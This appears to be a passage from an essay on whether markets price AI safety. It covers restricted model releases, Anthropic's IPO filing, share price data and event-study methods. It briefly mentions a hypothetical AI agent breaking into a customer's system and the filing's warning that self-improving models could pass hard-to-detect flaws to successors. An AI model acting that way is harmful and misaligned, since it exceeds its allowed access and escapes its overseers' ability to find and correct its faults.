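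OpenAI has not said what this cost. If its annual recurring revenue really was near $70 billion, and GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised sales by 5% for one quarter, OpenAI lost about $0.9 billion in sales. The 5% is made up for illustration. The loss would be larger if customers moved to Claude Opus 5.5 and stayed. But by late October thezvi was waiting for version 6.2, so OpenAI may have lost only a few months' sales of one model.

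Developers restricted access to other models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to chosen organisations, because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. In September OpenAI limited access to the full cybersecurity abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted initial access.

A shortage of computing power could also explain such restrictions. If every chip is busy, a developer gives up less revenue by holding a model back. If an hour on a chip earns $10 serving the current model and would earn $13 serving the new one, withholding the new model costs $3 an hour, because the chip still earns $10 from the old one. Anthropic appears to have been short of chips a few months later. *Anthropic-IPO*, an article on the German site finanzen.net, reports that the company blamed its third-quarter operating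 loss mainly on $5 billion of computing it had to buy at short notice, at much higher prices than under long-term contracts.

A shortage of computing power can't explain everything Anthropic did, though. In June it offered Fable 5 to the general public but limited Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group. Both use about the same computing power to answer a question, so restricting only Mythos 5 saved little of it. That restriction makes sense only if Anthropic was worried about what people would do with the model, or about the consequences for the company. The earlier decision to hold back Mythos Preview is harder to interpret, because safety and the shortage were both reasons to do so.

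Restriction also brings publicity. When OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019 for fear of misuse, critics accused it of hype, and it released the full model that November without any obvious disaster. A developer that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also advertising the model's capability. The publicity may recover some of the lost sales, and selected customers may pay more for something their competitors can't get. A developer can benefit in these ways and still be sincere about the danger.

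### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic described its approach in the filing as "different" from that of a typical company and pointed to its guardrails and to programmes that give trusted users access to restricted abilities. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company also presented the share offering as a step towards reducing the dangers of AI. These passages present safety as a reason to buy the shares but don't estimate how much it earns the company.

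The company was slightly more concrete about cost. According to Wang and Soni, it said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. The funds were limited only relative to its plans. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, against about $895 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The filing gave no such figure for safety research.

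Anthropic's IPO filing describes two opposite risks related to safety. The first is that its models may not be safe enough. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports the company's warning that models which help build their successors could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate". The second is that the company's public support for safety may make enemies. Drawing on Politico, Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* lists investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government purchasing and visa decisions affecting staff as possible consequences. These were plausible after the Pentagon dispute. However, they come from campaigning for safety, and a developer that did the same research quietly might avoid most of them.

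Risk factors filled 28% of the public prospectus. SpaceX, which owns xAI and sold shares in June, gave them about 38 of the 277 pages in its main text, or 14%, according to Wang and Soni. The comparison is suggestive, but SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so it had more than AI to describe.

thezvi came away with almost the opposite impression from the newspapers, which led with human extinction. He wrote that the filing mentions existential risk briefly and treats alignment mostly as a routine problem. In his view Anthropic wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and it played down both the danger and its willingness to "pay real costs for safety". He also took the core of the business plan to be AI that improves itself, which Anthropic said it needed in order to keep up with its rivals.

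These readings differ partly because the readers compare the filing with different things. Most prospectuses don't mention extinction, so a reporter notices a paragraph about it. thezvi has followed Anthropic's own warnings for years and notices how much milder this version is. His reading also deserves some weight because investors who felt misled could sue, so executives who expected to give up large profits for safety would be wise to say so clearly before selling the shares. But the filing discloses the duty to balance profit against Anthropic's public purpose, and the company's lawyers may have thought that was enough.

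Investors have little power to change the balance. According to The Tech Portal, the seven founders together hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. thezvi thought the founders would run the company in practice, and that the trust looked more like a body for good governance than for AI safety. So the company could forgo profits for safety without asking investors.

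Some investors had tried to rate these arrangements before the details were public. PitchBook's June 2026 scorecard gave Anthropic 8.0 for "governance optionality" and said the filing could move the score anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5 (PitchBook, 2026). The analysts evidently saw more downside than upside. Their open questions included whether the founders would have control and whether the trust would keep its status. The answers affect how far anyone can protect safety spending, but they don't measure how safe the models are.

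### What the share price can show

Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and the price swung widely after trading began on 19 November. Figures for the days after the debut come from CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* and UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*.

| Date | Price | Compared with the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | +34% |
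| 19 November, highest | $115.10 | +39% |
| 19 November, close | just over $97 | +17% |
| 25 November, lowest | $73.85 | −11% |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | +46% |

At the offer price of $83, the outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion. The rise from the low of 25 November to the close on 3 December added more than $600 billion to their value. If investors had been paying an extra 5% for Anthropic's safety, the premium would have been about $55 billion at the offer price, a small part of what the shares gained and lost within a fortnight.

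Even a steady price would not reveal the premium. A simple formula for the value of a company is

V = D / (r − g + h)

where D is the cash it can pay its owners next year, r the yearly return investors demand, g the yearly growth they expect and h the yearly chance of an incident that destroys the company. Suppose D is $55 billion, r is 10%, g is 6% and h is 1%. The value is 55/0.05, or $1.1 trillion. If safety research halves h, the value rises to 55/0.045, or about $1.22 trillion. But it rises by exactly as much if safety stays the same and investors expect growth of 6.5% instead of 6%. These inputs are invented to match the offer price. They show that safety could be worth a great deal to shareholders, and also that nobody could tell from the price whether they were paying for it.

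Investors had many other things to consider. On the first day, the Nasdaq Composite index rose as much as 1.9% at the open before turning down. The 980 million shares on sale were about 7% of the shares outstanding, and agreements with the company stopped most earlier holders from selling immediately, so a fairly small number of buyers and sellers set the price. The shares could also join the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days, which would require some funds to buy them.

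Anthropic's shares first traded 34% above their offer price, compared with 11% for SpaceX. The gap may reflect a low offer price rather than a reward for Anthropic's caution. People had been discussing a value of $2 trillion for Anthropic in early October, but the offer valued it at $1.5 trillion, even counting shares not yet issued.

The reported reasons for buying the shares don't include safety either. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) quotes Lukas Muehlbauer, an analyst at the research firm IPOX, who thought some of the demand might come from investors afraid of missing a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company. Seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale. Several of them sell Anthropic chips or cloud computing, so they gain from its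 growth whatever they think of its safety. Analysts at the bank Baird based their forecast of $125 a share on strong adoption of AI in 2027.

Safe Superintelligence appears to be a cleaner case of investors pricing safety. Sutskever founded it with two others in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI, and said its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would sell nothing before then. Investors valued it at $5 billion that September and $32 billion the following April. It had no revenue, so customers and sales growth can't explain the price.

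Sutskever's record could explain Safe Superintelligence's $32 billion valuation. He had helped build several of the systems that began the current era of AI, and investors could have been betting that he would do so again, safely or not. In July 2025 investors valued Thinking Machines Lab at $12 billion. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, had founded it only months earlier, and it had no product yet and did not make safety its whole purpose. The $20 billion difference between the two valuations isn't a price for safety, because the founders, timing and research plans also differed. These valuations also come from sales of a small part of each company. Start-up investors often have the right to get their money back before other shareholders are paid, so they may pay a price per share that they wouldn't pay for the whole business.

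### How an event study would isolate safety

An event study avoids some of these problems because it counts only the part of a price change that movements in the broader market don't explain. It first needs several months of ordinary trading, and for Anthropic, 120 trading days would run until about May 2027. It also needs a list of unexpected safety news, with the time each item became public.

Suppose Anthropic's shares normally move 1.5% for every 1% move in the market. On the day it discloses that an agent has broken into a customer's system, the market falls 1% and the shares fall 4%. The abnormal return is −4 + 1.5 = −2.5%, which at the closing price of 3 December is about $40 billion. But if the shares often move 4% for no clear reason, a fall of 2.5% on one day could easily be chance. Averaging over many events helps. To detect an average effect of size δ when the daily noise is σ,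 a researcher needs roughly

N = (2σ/δ)²

events. With noise of 4% and an effect of 1%, N is 64. Developers have not had 64 comparable safety incidents, and everyone should hope that they don't.

Choosing a market benchmark is harder than usual. NBC attributed the Nasdaq's rise on the morning of Anthropic's debut to relief about the debut, according to The Tech Portal. If news about Anthropic moves the whole market, subtracting the market's movement removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. Comparing with other AI companies has a similar weakness, since a serious accident at one may frighten investors in all of them. The comparison would then show only whether the responsible developer's shares fell more than the others'.

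The news must also concern safety alone. UA.News reports that on 30 November Baird published its favourable forecast and Amodei published an essay on how to regulate AI. Anthropic's shares were in the middle of a six-day rise, and a daily price can't separate the effects of the two publications. Even when nothing else happens that day, the announcement of a pause is ambiguous, because investors learn both that the company will be careful, which may lower the risk of disaster, and that a product will be late. A fall in the price would show only that the delay had the larger effect.

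Alphabet has traded publicly long enough for a rough version of the calculation. On 8 February 2023 its shares fell 7.7% after Reuters pointed out that an advertisement for its Bard chatbot contained a false claim about a space telescope. The American market fell about 1.1% that day. If Alphabet usually moves 1.1% for every 1% in the market, the abnormal return was about −6.5%. The loss of around $100 billion was probably too large for one factual error to explain. Microsoft had shown its new AI search engine the day before, and the mistake made Google look as if it was falling behind, so much of the loss probably reflected doubts about Google's AI capability.

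In February 2024 Google's Gemini model produced historically inaccurate pictures, including racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War, because Google had tuned it too strongly to show a range of people. Google switched off pictures of people on Thursday 22 February, and Alphabet's shares fell more than 4% the following Monday, while the overall market barely moved. Work meant to prevent one harm seems to have cost shareholders money, but the link is uncertain because investors normally react to public news much faster than this.

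The breaches of July 2026 came too early for a direct test because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed. Researchers could look at companies that owned part of them, but the effect would be small. If a company worth $3 trillion owns a quarter of a developer worth $1 trillion, a 10% fall in the developer's value lowers the owner's by only 0.8%. The Korea Times reported that investors expect OpenAI to be the industry's next big listing. Once both companies' shares trade, a researcher could subtract one's return from the other's on days when only one has an incident, which would remove most of the effect of news that affects them equally.
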